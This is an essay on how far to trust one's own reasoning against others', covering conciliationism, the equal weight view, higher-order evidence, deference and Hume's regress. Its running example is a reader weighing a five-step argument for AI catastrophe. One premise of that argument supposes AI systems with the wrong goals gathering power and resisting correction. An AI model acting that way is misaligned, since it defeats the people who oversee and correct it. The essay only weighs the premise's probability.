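# How far to trust one's own reasoning against that of others, with AI risk as the hard case

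## The problem and the terms needed to state it

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies how people should respond when they learn that others have reached a different conclusion. Much of the literature concerns small matters, such as how to split a restaurant bill, because these are easy to control. The same problem arises with far more at stake when someone reasons to a conclusion that most informed people reject. The claim that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe is a hard example.

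Suppose a reader, Ruth, works through a five-step argument for that claim: developers will build systems that plan and act better than people do; they will give those systems wide freedom to act; they will fail to give the systems exactly the goals they intended; systems with the wrong goals will gather power and resist correction; and nobody will stop them in time. Ruth checks each step, looks up the usual objections and finds no flaw in the argument. She gives each step about a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, which multiplies to 59%, and she settles on 60%. Then she learns that many able people who know the argument as well as she does give its conclusion a probability below 1%.

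The argument has not changed, and the sceptics need not have found a flaw in it. Someone who gives each of the same five steps a little under 40% also arrives below 1%. So Ruth may find no mistake that she could point to, in her reasoning or theirs, because they may differ only in how likely they think the steps are.

### Ruth's two numbers

Ruth's 60% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Such numbers are somewhat artificial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) concedes, but they allow more precision than "believes" and "doubts". They also let us say that Ruth disagrees with a sceptic whose credence is 1%, even if both say that a catastrophe is possible.

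When Ruth finishes the argument, 0.6 is also her own impression, the credence she reaches from the arguments alone. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021) allows an impression to take in other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold their beliefs. If a sceptic gives Ruth a good explanation of why the fourth step fails, her own impression should fall. If the sceptic gives her only a number, her own impression should not change, but her all-things-considered credence may. This is the credence she holds after also counting what others think and how reliable everyone is. According to the forum entry *Independent impression*, the distinction seems to have come into use through a blog comment in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in the opinions of others.

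Confusing the two numbers leads people to count some opinions twice. Suppose a friend's own impression is 0.2, but after hearing Ruth's 0.6 the friend reports the midpoint, 0.4. Ruth takes this for an independent opinion, averages it with her own, and gets 0.5. She believes she has given her own impression half the weight, but she has given it three quarters, because her friend had already given it half the weight in the 0.4.

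### Who the others are, and what their disagreement is evidence of

Some of the sceptics may be Ruth's epistemic peers, meaning people who are as well informed as she is and as likely to be right on this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that affect that likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, attentiveness and bias. Peers need not match on every factor. Ruth may have spent longer on the argument than a sceptic who has spent twenty years building the systems it is about. Nobody has measured whether those advantages cancel out, and in most real disagreements neither party can say who is better placed. The entry compares such disagreements to comparing two people's weights. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but someone with no idea who is heavier has to decide much as if they did. If the comparison holds, Ruth gains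 little by pointing out that no one has proved the sceptics to be her equals.

Ruth might accept the others as equals in advance, then change her mind about that once she hears their answer. In the encyclopedia's example, a person is very sure that the planet is warming and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is just as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly. He says that if Taylor turned out to deny it, there would be a 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, that he was right and Taylor was wrong. Philosophers dispute when this reasoning is fair. Even if it is fair, it would favor Ruth's answer much less, because her 60% gives her odds of only 3 to 2.

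The sceptics' numbers are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. They bear on whether Ruth has reasoned well, not directly on computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet it would seem reckless of her to fly on at full confidence. Ruth found no flaw when she checked the argument, but, like Aisha's feeling of clear-headedness, this supports the argument only to the extent that she would have noticed a flaw if there were one.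 The disagreement of able people is a reason to wonder whether she would have.

So far Ruth has mostly taken an inside view, judging the case by a model of its details. Taking an outside view means judging it by how similar cases, or similar reasoners, have fared. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017), which argues for deferring to others far more than most people do, illustrates the difference with a mother who plans to bet against Google's share price. One could take the inside view and argue with her about Google, or take the outside view and point out that she will be betting against hedge funds with better data, and that amateur day traders tend not to make money. To take the outside view of her own case, Ruth would ask how people fared in the past when an argument persuaded them that an unprecedented disaster was likely. It is hard to choose which people to compare her with,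 because her argument resembles in some respects both those of prophets of doom and those of scientists who warned early of a real hazard.

A contrarian claim is one that most of the relevant experts reject or give a low credence. Ruth's claim is contrarian if the people whose estimates are below 1% are those experts, but people disagree about who counts as an expert on AI.

Calibration, the match between stated credences and frequencies, is a way to check numbers such as 0.6. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach to self-doubt, which is to treat oneself as a measuring instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability. But calibrating an instrument takes more than one reading. Ruth could be well calibrated at 60% over a hundred claims and still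 be badly wrong about this one, and whatever happens with AI, one outcome will not show whether 60% was sensible.

### What a procedure would need

With four pieces of information, Ruth could work out her all-things-considered credence more or less by arithmetic.

1. How reliable she is on this question.
2. How reliable the sceptics are on it.
3. How far their errors, and hers, share a cause.
4. What each side knows that the other does not.

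The first is not her general cleverness, nor her record on other subjects, unless skill there carries over. For the second, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks a novice may use to identify expertise: the arguments the rival experts give, the agreement of further experts, appraisals and credentials from third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The first four are hard for Ruth to use, which leaves track records. To weigh the arguments, she has to rely on her own reasoning again. To count further experts, or to trust whoever grants the credentials, she must already be able to tell who the experts are. Interests could bias either side, since some sceptics earn their living by building AI and some of the alarmed earn theirs by warning about it.

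The third item determines how much weight a crowd's opinion deserves. In Lewis's toy model, individual guesses scatter around the truth, and the average of a hundred guesses has a tenth of the expected error of a single guess. This holds only if the errors are independent. If a hundred sceptics all absorbed the same assumption from the same teachers, Ruth has heard something closer to one opinion than a hundred. The same is true of the people who share her 60% if they all read the same few authors.

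The fourth item covers evidence that only one side has. Ruth cannot claim that the sceptics have missed the argument, since we are assuming they know it. They may know something that she does not, such as a reply so familiar to specialists that nobody has bothered to write it down. She may also think she has a new consideration, but Lewis observes that most people who think this are mistaken, because the experts already know the point and think it weak, or it is already in print, or it is irrelevant. He suggests publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their views.

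When all four are known, the answer looks easy, but philosophers still disagree about it. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* imagines two people who are equally intelligent, rational and well informed, with the same starting assumptions, one at 80% and the other at 20%. If they have no time to discuss it, each is as likely as the other to be missing something, and both should go to 50%. (Ruth and one such twin at 1% would meet at about 30%.) The post goes on to argue that this reasonable humility clashes with attempts to turn it into a formal system. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends conciliationism, the view that a peer's disagreement should move one's credence substantially towards theirs, after recounting that it has received both an "obituary" and a verdict of "no hope".

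### Questions with feedback and questions without

Some people have most of the four items. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Janice and Danny have taken the same mathematics classes for years. They know that when their homework answers differed, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. When they next disagree, and neither has had more time or sleep than the other, Danny can use their marked homework to compare their abilities instead of relying on his feelings about his own.

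Weather forecasting is the same thing on an industrial scale. The US National Weather Service combines over one hundred models into a single forecast, its *National Blend of Models* page explains, and for many quantities it sets the weight of each model by its recent errors. Veenhuis (2015) describes how this works. The system first keeps a running estimate of each model's bias, and updates it whenever an observation comes in:

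new bias = (1 − α) × old bias + α × (forecast − observation)

Here α is a small number that sets how quickly past errors lose influence. The system keeps a separate estimate for each location, lead time and weather variable, so a model whose three-day forecasts are too warm in one valley is corrected for that specific error. It then tracks the average size of the errors that remain after correction and weights the models accordingly. Each model's reliability is therefore measured for the specific question. The same archive can show which models tend to be wrong at the same time. If one model draws on better information than the others, its score improves even if no one can explain why.

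Human forecasters benefit from feedback too. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities. Bickel, Floehr and Kim later analysed 7 million forecasts of the chance of rain, from three providers over twelve months. An earlier study they cite, of about 169,000 forecasts by The Weather Channel, found fairly good calibration less than three days ahead and worse calibration beyond that. It also found that the company tended to avoid forecasting 50%, the kind of specific bad habit that feedback on this scale can reveal.

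Even in meteorology, the procedure works only where there is feedback. For some elements, such as visibility and snow accumulation, forecasters lack a good enough reconstruction of past weather to score the models against. The National Weather Service (2026) told users of the blend that, for these elements, a group of forecasters and researchers decides which models deserve the most weight, and that those decisions are "very subjective".

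Ruth's forecast is harder to score than a snowfall forecast, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and non-catastrophes on which to test her or anyone else. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If the question has a deadline and it passes without a catastrophe, the result is only modest evidence for the sceptic's view. Someone at 1% gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and Ruth gave it 0.4, so it is only about two and a half times as probable on the sceptic's number as on hers. The evidence also arrives after the decisions for which she wanted it. Narrower questions about AI, such as whether a system will pass a certain test by a certain date, are settled sooner, so people can build up scores on them. But nobody has a score that shows how far skill at those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

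### The price of the two easy answers

Without the four inputs, Ruth might adopt a blanket policy, such as always deferring. This works well for most people on most subjects, and it would have kept many amateur day traders from losing their savings. Lewis goes nearly that far with his thesis of strong modesty, on which one's own view should count no more than that of one other peer. But every truth that experts now accept was once a minority view, and a community in which everybody deferred could not move from the old consensus to a better one. Its consensus would not be worth deferring to either, since its members would only be repeating one another's opinions. *Epistemic modesty* raises the related problem that if one equal can pull any belief down to 50%, the opinions of billions must be so overwhelming that no rational person could ever defy a consensus. Lougheed (2019) makes a limited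 case for standing firm, based on the benefits that disagreement brings to inquiry. A deferential person can recover some of those benefits by acting on their all-things-considered credence while continuing to argue from their own impression. However, it is not obvious how many people would work for ten years on an idea to which they gave an all-things-considered credence of 1%.

Ruth could instead never defer. Under that policy, to use Lewis's example, somebody who thinks the bins go out on Thursday and sees every neighbour's bin out on Tuesday would have no reason to think again. More seriously, a rule that lets Ruth keep her 60% merely because the argument still convinces her would also let a crank keep his 99%. He too has checked the argument and found no flaw. He also believes that the experts are missing something, and he usually has an explanation involving their careers or their closed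 minds. Lewis asks anybody who dismisses the experts in this way, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts are biased does not answer the question, since the critic may be just as biased and know less.

Philosophical argument and mathematics bear on what rule would be better than these two, and experiments show how people actually weigh their own judgement against that of others. On AI, there are surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments and the track records of individual thinkers.

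## Philosophical arguments about disagreeing with equals and with experts

The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill equally with four other people after adding a 20% tip. He works out the shares in his head and gets $43 each, while a friend does the same and gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, she was right as often as he was. Tonight neither is unusually tired, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and each feels about as sure as usual. He thinks it clear that he should become less confident of $43, and only a little less clear that he should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

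Most philosophers who reject conciliationism accept this verdict, but they disagree about the reason for it. That reason determines whether the verdict also applies to questions that a calculator can't settle.

The diner's reasoning to $43 gives him no new evidence about who made the mistake, even though it must have been his friend if that reasoning is right. Before the bill came, he would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. He already knew then that he would have convincing reasons for his own answer, whatever it turned out to be. Christensen compares the two diners to two watches of the same make, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20, where nobody would trust the first more because it was on his own wrist.

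### Inferring superiority from disagreement alone

Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that favouring one's own answer over an equal's leads to an absurdity. Two friends who initially consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, it is reasonable for one of them to be 70% confident that he is right. After a hundred disagreements, he will expect to have been right in about seventy. An equal judge would do that well about once in 25,000 such series, so he would have excellent evidence that he is the better judge. This is absurd because he has only compared their answers and judged both sets by his own.

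Elga calls this bootstrapping, and thinks it illegitimate even for someone who really is the better judge, because comparing lists would give that person no evidence of being better. Only a figure of 50% avoids the absurdity. A rule that people should trust an equal more than themselves fails in the same way, because it would let them infer that they were the worse judge.

He then extends the rule to people who are not equals. When someone disagrees with Ruth, she should be as confident that she is the one who is right as she would have been before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If she would have expected a certain friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements in hot weather, then she should be 80% confident that he is mistaken when they disagree in hot weather. If Ruth formed her view years before meeting the friend, she never judged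 him beforehand, so she should ask what she would think of his judgement if she set aside her own reasoning on the disputed question. Despite its name, this "equal weight view" does not always mean averaging two credences, and how to combine them is a separate mathematical problem.

Ruth could easily make the racegoer's mistake. She may think a sceptic is wrong about how AI systems acquire goals, about regulation and about how fast the technology is moving, and conclude that he has poor judgement about AI. Unless events have settled at least some of those questions, she is treating his disagreement with her as evidence that his judgement is poor.

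### Judging the other person without the disputed reasoning

These arguments rest on a principle called Independence. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states that someone deciding whether to revise a belief because another person disagrees should judge that person's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind the belief. Ruth breaks this rule if she infers from the likelihood of a catastrophe that the sceptics must have made a mistake, but she can object that one of them answered in a hurry, since that would count against him whichever side he had taken.

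A variant of the dinner case poses a problem for Independence. Suppose the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can surely ignore her, but his natural reason for doing so is that $450 cannot be right, and that is what they disagree about.

Someone who disagrees with an equal cannot justify keeping his view by pointing to how sure he is, as Christensen shows with a lottery of a million tickets. Each ticket's entry is the sum of three numbers on it. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds that she has lost, which was almost certain anyway. She adds them up and says that she has won. If she is not joking, he should become far less sure that she lost, even though the odds against her winning were about a million to one. One of them added wrong, and it could as easily be him.

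He thinks the two cases differ in the kind of reasoning involved. At dinner he has checked whether a share exceeds the total. People hardly ever get this check wrong, and his friend has apparently not made it. Independence allows him to use this because it is a fact about his reasoning, not the reasoning itself. To test this, he imagines two savants who can each simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are very occasionally wrong, and today they disagree about a number. Each should doubt their own answer, however obvious it looks to them.

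Elga explains a similar case, in which the two answers are $28 and $280, by what the diner would have said before doing the sum: if his friend's answer struck him as insane, she was probably the one who had gone wrong. This explanation works only if the astonishment is one-sided. If she finds his answer equally insane, and each of them has had to back down in about half of past cases of mutual astonishment, he should again be only 50% confident that he is right. Bogardus (2009) defends the equal weight view in *A vindication of the equal-weight view* but finds both explanations inadequate.

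Ruth may feel that a probability below 1% is as absurd as a share of $450. But some sceptics feel the same about her 60%, so her astonishment is weak evidence that they are wrong. She would have a stronger case if she had made a simple, highly reliable check that they had not, but the five-step argument contains no such check.

In another version of the dinner, the diner works out $43 on paper, checks it, and repeats it on a good calculator, getting the same answer every time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says $45. Christensen thinks the diner may stay confident here. Two people who take such precautions almost never disagree about a simple sum, so something strange must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, lying or only going through the motions, and the diner can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for his friend. Disagreements about AI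 need no strange explanation, because careful, sober and sincere people disagree about it every day. Knowing that she wasn't joking therefore gives Ruth almost no reason to stay confident.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Defenders of steadfast views, on which one may sometimes keep one's credence despite a peer's disagreement, object that conciliationists discard evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly describes two peers who share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in a hypothesis. One correctly holds 0.2, while the other overrates the evidence and holds 0.8. If they meet and split the difference, both move to 0.5, and they would have done so whatever the evidence supported. The evidence therefore plays no part in the calculation, although it was all that mattered before they met.

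On Kelly's own total evidence view, Right and Wrong now have three things to consider: the original evidence, the fact that Right held 0.2, and the fact that Wrong held 0.8. The two opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, so together they favour neither side and pull the reasonable credence towards 0.5. The original evidence still favours 0.2, so the reasonable credence for both of them is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly gives no formula. If, for example, the original evidence deserved as much weight as the two opinions together, the answer would be 0.35, and Right would have to move by 0.15 while Wrong moved by 0.45. This seems fairer to Right, who read the evidence correctly.

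He also argues that the equal weight view makes rational belief too easy to achieve. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it and hold credences of 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and compromise at 0.8. The view implies that they are now reasonable, even though neither was reasonable before and the only new information each has is the other's similar mistake.

Christensen replies that conciliationism only describes the correct response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. Somebody can respond correctly to that and still have responded badly to all the other evidence, so the pair at 0.8 remain unreasonable, and so does Wrong at 0.5. He also argues that the same fact can count differently for different people. If he may have taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, he should doubt his own answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander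 working on the same problem has no reason to care about the pill. Likewise, a third person who had studied the evidence could weigh Right's opinion against Wrong's and stay below 0.5. Right cannot do this, because her own opinion is the one that needs checking. She has only Wrong's dissent to go by, so she should move all the way to 0.5.

Of the two, Kelly better describes what an ideal judge would conclude, but his view is less useful to someone in Ruth's position. It gives more weight to whoever read the evidence correctly, and Wrong thinks he did. Kelly admits that people cannot simply see whether they have read it correctly. In his example, a mathematician has a sound proof of a conjecture, but one colleague after another examines it and declares it unsound. Kelly says she should become less confident, even though she is right.

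A proof is also about the strongest evidence anyone can have, and on the total evidence view, the stronger the evidence, the less other people's opinions should count against it. Kelly can therefore explain the $450 share more simply. The total printed on the bill is such strong evidence that the friend's opinion hardly counts. Ruth's argument is much weaker than a proof or a printed total, because it rests on five estimates of about 90%, none of which she could prove. Kelly also accepts that independent opinions count for more as their number grows, until they swamp the original evidence. So if Ruth faces many able and independent sceptics, he and the conciliationists will give her nearly the same advice. Their advice will differ if the sceptics are few, or if most of them took their opinion from the same source.

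Another way to stand firm is to deny that anyone has made a mistake. Kelly is inclined to think that evidence can leave room for more than one reasonable credence, so that someone at 0.7 and someone slightly lower can each regard the other as perfectly reasonable. Christensen tests the idea on two doctors treating a gravely ill patient. One gives the first of two diagnoses 65% and the other gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciating. It would be odd for the first doctor to say that his colleague's 35% is just as well supported as his own 65%, and then order the painful treatment because 65% is the figure he happened to reach. Christensen once thought that conciliationism depended on there being a single best response to the evidence, but in an interview with 3:16 he said that he now regards the two issues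 as largely separate. Ruth doesn't have to decide whether the evidence on AI permits a range of credences. Even if it does, this defence would require her to believe that it permits everything from under 1% to 60%, and then she would have little reason to act on the top of the range.

### When people disagree about everything nearby

If the opinions of equals deserve equal weight, it seems that thoughtful people must give up nearly all their opinions on politics, ethics and philosophy, because they have equals on every side of these debates. Elga thinks they can avoid this, but his reason also limits the cases to which his equal-weight view applies.

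He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann considers Beth intelligent, honest and well informed, but thinks she was wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed: whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and what part rights play in ethics. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question in the relevant sense, and the equal weight view does not require Ann to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

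One can object that Ann is cheating by marking Beth's other answers against her own, and that she should instead treat the whole cluster as one large question and ask how reliable Beth is on it. Elga replies that this question has no answer. One can sensibly ask what somebody thinks of Jennifer Lopez leaving aside what the tabloids say, but not leaving aside that the Earth exists, because too much else goes with it. If Ann sets aside everything connected with abortion, she loses most of her ethical outlook, including her views on what makes someone a good judge of ethics, so she has no definite opinion of Beth left to consult. Elga accepts that when two people agree on more than Ann and Beth do, each must give the other's view real weight.

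This implies, uncomfortably, that people should defer most to those who already think as they do. Elga accepts this, and adds that on his view people should still defer far more than most do. Christensen is not sure Elga's argument works, because Ann still knows that Beth is human, clever, honest and familiar with the arguments, and that may be enough for Ann to assess her to some degree. The pressure to compromise also seems to fade gradually as a disagreement widens, whereas Ann either has a definite opinion of Beth or does not.

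He proposes instead to settle who bears the burden of proof. One rule would require Ruth to move towards a critic unless she has independent reason to think herself more reliable. He argues that this is too strong. Suppose a man in a foil hat says that Elvis has told him nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes so many of Ruth's beliefs at once that she has nothing neutral left with which to show she is the better judge, so she would have to give way. His preferred rule requires her to move only as far as she has independent reason to think the critic about as reliable as she is. Under that rule, wider disagreement leaves less neutral ground for such reasons, and so less pressure to move. If nobody has measured how Ruth's judgement compares with the sceptics', she must give way under the first rule, but under the second she need move only as far as she has good evidence of their reliability.

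Even so, there is something suspicious about using such an exemption against one colleague after another. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026), a paper mainly about the objection that conciliationism undermines itself, cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers. Their opinions did not fall into a few large schools, and someone would probably disagree with a randomly chosen philosopher on about half of the survey's hundred questions. A philosopher who is confident of his answers to most of the questions must therefore think himself either very lucky or far more talented than nearly everyone else in the profession.

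### Whether AI risk is such a web

The dispute about AI resembles the one between Ann and Beth in some ways. Ruth and a sceptic may disagree about what future systems will be like, whether they will have anything worth calling goals, how well companies and governments cope with danger, and whether a long argument about an unprecedented event is worth much. They may also disagree about whether someone becomes a good judge of the matter by building the systems, forecasting world events, or reasoning carefully about things that have not happened yet. If Ruth has to set all of that aside, it is hard to say how reliable she thinks the sceptic is.

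But the two of them share a great deal that Ann and Beth do not. They accept the same statistics and the same kinds of experiment, they can usually agree on what a present-day system did in a given test, and they can both make predictions about the next year and see whose are more accurate. People can also accept one step of the argument without accepting the next. Many could accept that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals and still expect somebody to notice and intervene.

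How far Ruth should revise her estimate therefore depends on the sceptic. Suppose he agrees with her on the first four steps, at 90% each, which gives 66%. To end up at 1%, he must give the fifth step, that nobody stops the systems in time, a probability of about 1.5%. They then disagree only about whether people would act, and Ruth can ask what she thought of his judgement on that subject before she heard his number. If she thought it as good as hers, the equal weight view applies in full. A sceptic who gives every step a little under 40% is more like Beth. Ruth has less neutral ground on which to assess his judgement, so on Christensen's graded version she has less reason to revise her estimate, though still some.

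Ruth might argue that the number of disagreements counts in her favor. In an example of Kelly's, a student disagrees with a stranger in a seminar about one claim, then finds that they disagree about dozens of others. It seems reasonable for the student to trust the stranger less and less, and Kelly offers this as an objection to the bootstrapping argument. Christensen replies with an example in which 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right only 1% of the time. You have very good reason to think that yours is not one of the careless ones, but you know nothing about the stranger's. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two almanacs err independently, one disagreement should lower your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98% to 60%. After a second disagreement, on a different question, your confidence in the first answer should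 rise to 93%, because the stranger probably has one of the careless almanacs.

This example depends on two conditions, and Ruth meets neither. First, the questions must be independent of one another. Her five disagreements with a sceptic could all come from a single difference in outlook, in which case they count as little more than one disagreement. Second, she must have had good reason beforehand to trust her own almanac more than his. If most informed people side with the sceptic, an onlooker who suspected that one of the two had a bad copy would check hers first.

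### Deferring to people who know more

Many of the people who disagree with Ruth know the subject better than she does. Elga's rule covers them too. If she would have expected an expert to be right in nine out of ten of their disagreements, she should now think it 90% likely that he is right in this one. Complete deference is rarely sensible, though. If a trusted weather forecaster predicts a rain of eggplants, one should conclude that the forecaster is no longer reliable.

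Sometimes the less expert person knows something that the expert does not. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that a forecaster who doesn't know this gives rain a 5% chance. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. This does not help Ruth, because the sceptics already know her argument.

All this assumes that she can tell who the experts are and how good they are. Goldman (2001), who proposed the five kinds of evidence for identifying expertise, had in mind a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. A novice who cannot follow the arguments can still notice if one expert never answers the other's objections. That is some evidence of who knows more, but a practised debater can fake it. Track records are better evidence, because anybody may be able to check a prediction that only a specialist could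 make, such as the date of an eclipse.

Goldman's treatment of agreement among experts explains why counting how many experts agree is unreliable. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert would assert a certain claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her assertion has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view independently, the ratios multiply to 16 and the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. If the second expert is instead a disciple who repeats whatever the first one says, he would agree with her whether the claim was true or false. His ratio is therefore 1, and the listener's confidence should stay at 80% however many such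 disciples agree.

A follower's agreement can be evidence even if he does not work independently of his teacher. Suppose he checks her reasoning, always agrees when she is right, and catches a quarter of her mistakes. His agreement is then about 1.33 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong (1 to 0.75), and the listener can raise his confidence to 84%. Kelly refers to Goldman's analysis when discussing an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction in the theory of meaning, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he could not believe that this was an accident. He should therefore give less weight to how many people are on each side and rely more on the arguments.

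### Whether to think it through at all

Michael Huemer (2005) doubts that ordinary people should try to weigh the arguments on such questions. He compares three policies for someone facing a controversial issue: adopt the view of most experts, form no opinion, or study the arguments and decide for oneself. Teachers of critical thinking recommend the third. Huemer argues that where the experts agree, adopting their view is more reliable, because they have usually had more time, knowledge and practice than the person checking their conclusions. Where they disagree, many people with those advantages are evidently wrong, and a beginner has no reason to expect to do better, so it is safer to suspend judgement. On this reasoning, Ruth's evenings with the five-step argument have mainly made her more confident.

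But somebody who defers must still use their own reasoning to choose whom to defer to. A person with toothache has little trouble doing this, because finding a dentist is much easier than learning dentistry. It is a serious difficulty for Ruth, because people disagree about who the experts on AI catastrophe are almost as much as they disagree about the catastrophe itself.

Suspending judgement works for someone who only has to believe a claim, deny it or do neither, but Ruth also needs a credence, because she may respond differently to a 1% chance of catastrophe than to a 30% chance. Declaring herself neutral would not give her one, since a credence of 50% would put her among the alarmed. And if she wants to know whether the experts' opinions are independent, or which of the five steps they reject, she must study the arguments to some extent even to defer well. Huemer's case is strongest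 against trusting her own verdict over theirs after she has studied the arguments.

Experts can be in Ruth's position too. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. They are in some ways worse off than ordinary novices, because they are used to being right, argue well, and have people who listen to them. They may not know enough about the new field to see what they are missing. Trespassers can defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that their own skills transfer to it. Sometimes one of these is true, but they need to know the other field fairly well to be entitled to say so, and almost by definition they don't.

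Some people should still work outside their own field. Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence and skills from several fields at once, and a person who stays within one field can answer only part of such a question. Ruth's question is one of them. An engineer who has built AI systems for twenty years is within his field on the third step, whether developers can give a system the goals they intend. On the fifth, whether anyone would stop a dangerous system in time, he may be a layman, and a historian of industrial accidents may know more. A philosopher who has written about AI for just as long may be outside his field on both steps.

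This suggests that Ruth should defer on individual steps rather than on the final number. If she takes the engineer's 40% for the third step and keeps her own 90% for the other four, her answer falls from 59% to 26%, still far above his 1%. She is entitled to keep her estimates for the other four only if nobody else knows more about those steps than she does.

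## Why any rule for trusting oneself must be judged by oneself

Ruth may decide to defer to the engineer on the third step, to the sceptics on everything, or to nobody. In each case, she has to make the decision with the same mind whose reliability she is trying to assess. She can check her reasoning first, but checking is more reasoning and can also go wrong.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that judging one's own reliability would, if carried through, destroy all belief. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. A careful person therefore compares how often her reasoning has been wrong with how often it has been right, and adjusts her confidence to match. So far this is sensible, and Hume points out that a mathematician similarly grows surer of a proof each time he goes over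 it, and surer still when his friends approve. But an estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs correcting too, as does each further correction, without end. Hume thought that every correction must weaken the original belief a little, and that infinitely many would bring "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

### Whether the doubts add up

Suppose Ruth finishes a long addition, feels certain of the total, and then remembers that she gets about nine in ten such sums right. Her confidence in the total falls to 90%. She then gives that estimate of her reliability a 90% chance of being correct, multiplies the two, and gets 81%. If she keeps correcting this way, she is at 35% after ten corrections and below 1% after 44.

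Something must be wrong with this regress, because it works equally well against the opposite belief. Multiplying by 0.9 would bring Ruth's 60% for a catastrophe below 1% after 39 corrections, and would do the same to a sceptic's 99% for no catastrophe after 44, although either there will be a catastrophe or there won't. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, reads Hume more charitably, taking his zero to mean having no opinion either way. That is 50% on the modern scale. The regress would then move both of them to 50%, lowering Ruth's probability of a catastrophe from 60% and raising the sceptic's from 1%, so the sceptic has no reason to welcome it.

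The multiplication goes wrong by leaving out the chance that someone reasoned badly and was right anyway. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, put it back:

credence in the claim = (credence if I reasoned well × chance that I did) + (credence if I reasoned badly × chance that I did)

In the first example, a person starts with 0.9 credence in a claim, thinks there is an 80% chance that she reasoned well, and would give the claim 0.6 if she had not. Her credence should fall only to 0.84. In the second, a person starts at 0.8 and thinks there is a 30% chance that she reasoned badly, but that if she did, she was too cautious and should have said 0.95. Doubting herself raises her credence to about 0.85.

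Even if every further doubt lowers confidence in a claim, that confidence need not fall to zero. Suppose that at every level a judgement has a 90% chance of being right if the judgement above it is sound, and a 40% chance if it is not. As levels are added, credence in the original claim falls from 90% to 85%, 82.5% and 81.25%. Each fall is half the size of the one before, so the credence never drops below 80%.

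If Ruth has no idea whether her estimate of 0.9 is too high or too low, further doubt does not lower her credence. Her true reliability might be 0.85 or 0.95, and if these are equally likely, the average is still 0.9. If she then suspects that each of those figures is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or too low, the possibilities are 0.82, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.98. The spread is wider, but the average is still 0.9. Her first doubt did lower her credence, because she started at certainty and could only go down.

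Uncertainty about one's own reliability affects how one should respond to new evidence. Someone who knows that she gets exactly 90% of sums right should be 90% confident in her next answer. So should someone who thinks it equally likely that she gets 80% right and that she never errs. If a teacher then finds a mistake in each person's earlier sums, the first should stay at 90%, but the second should drop to 80% because she now knows that she sometimes errs.

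This answers Hume's claim that logic alone destroys belief, but it takes the 0.9 for granted and assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Roush and colleagues insist that logic supplies neither; both have to come from a track record or other evidence about the reasoner.

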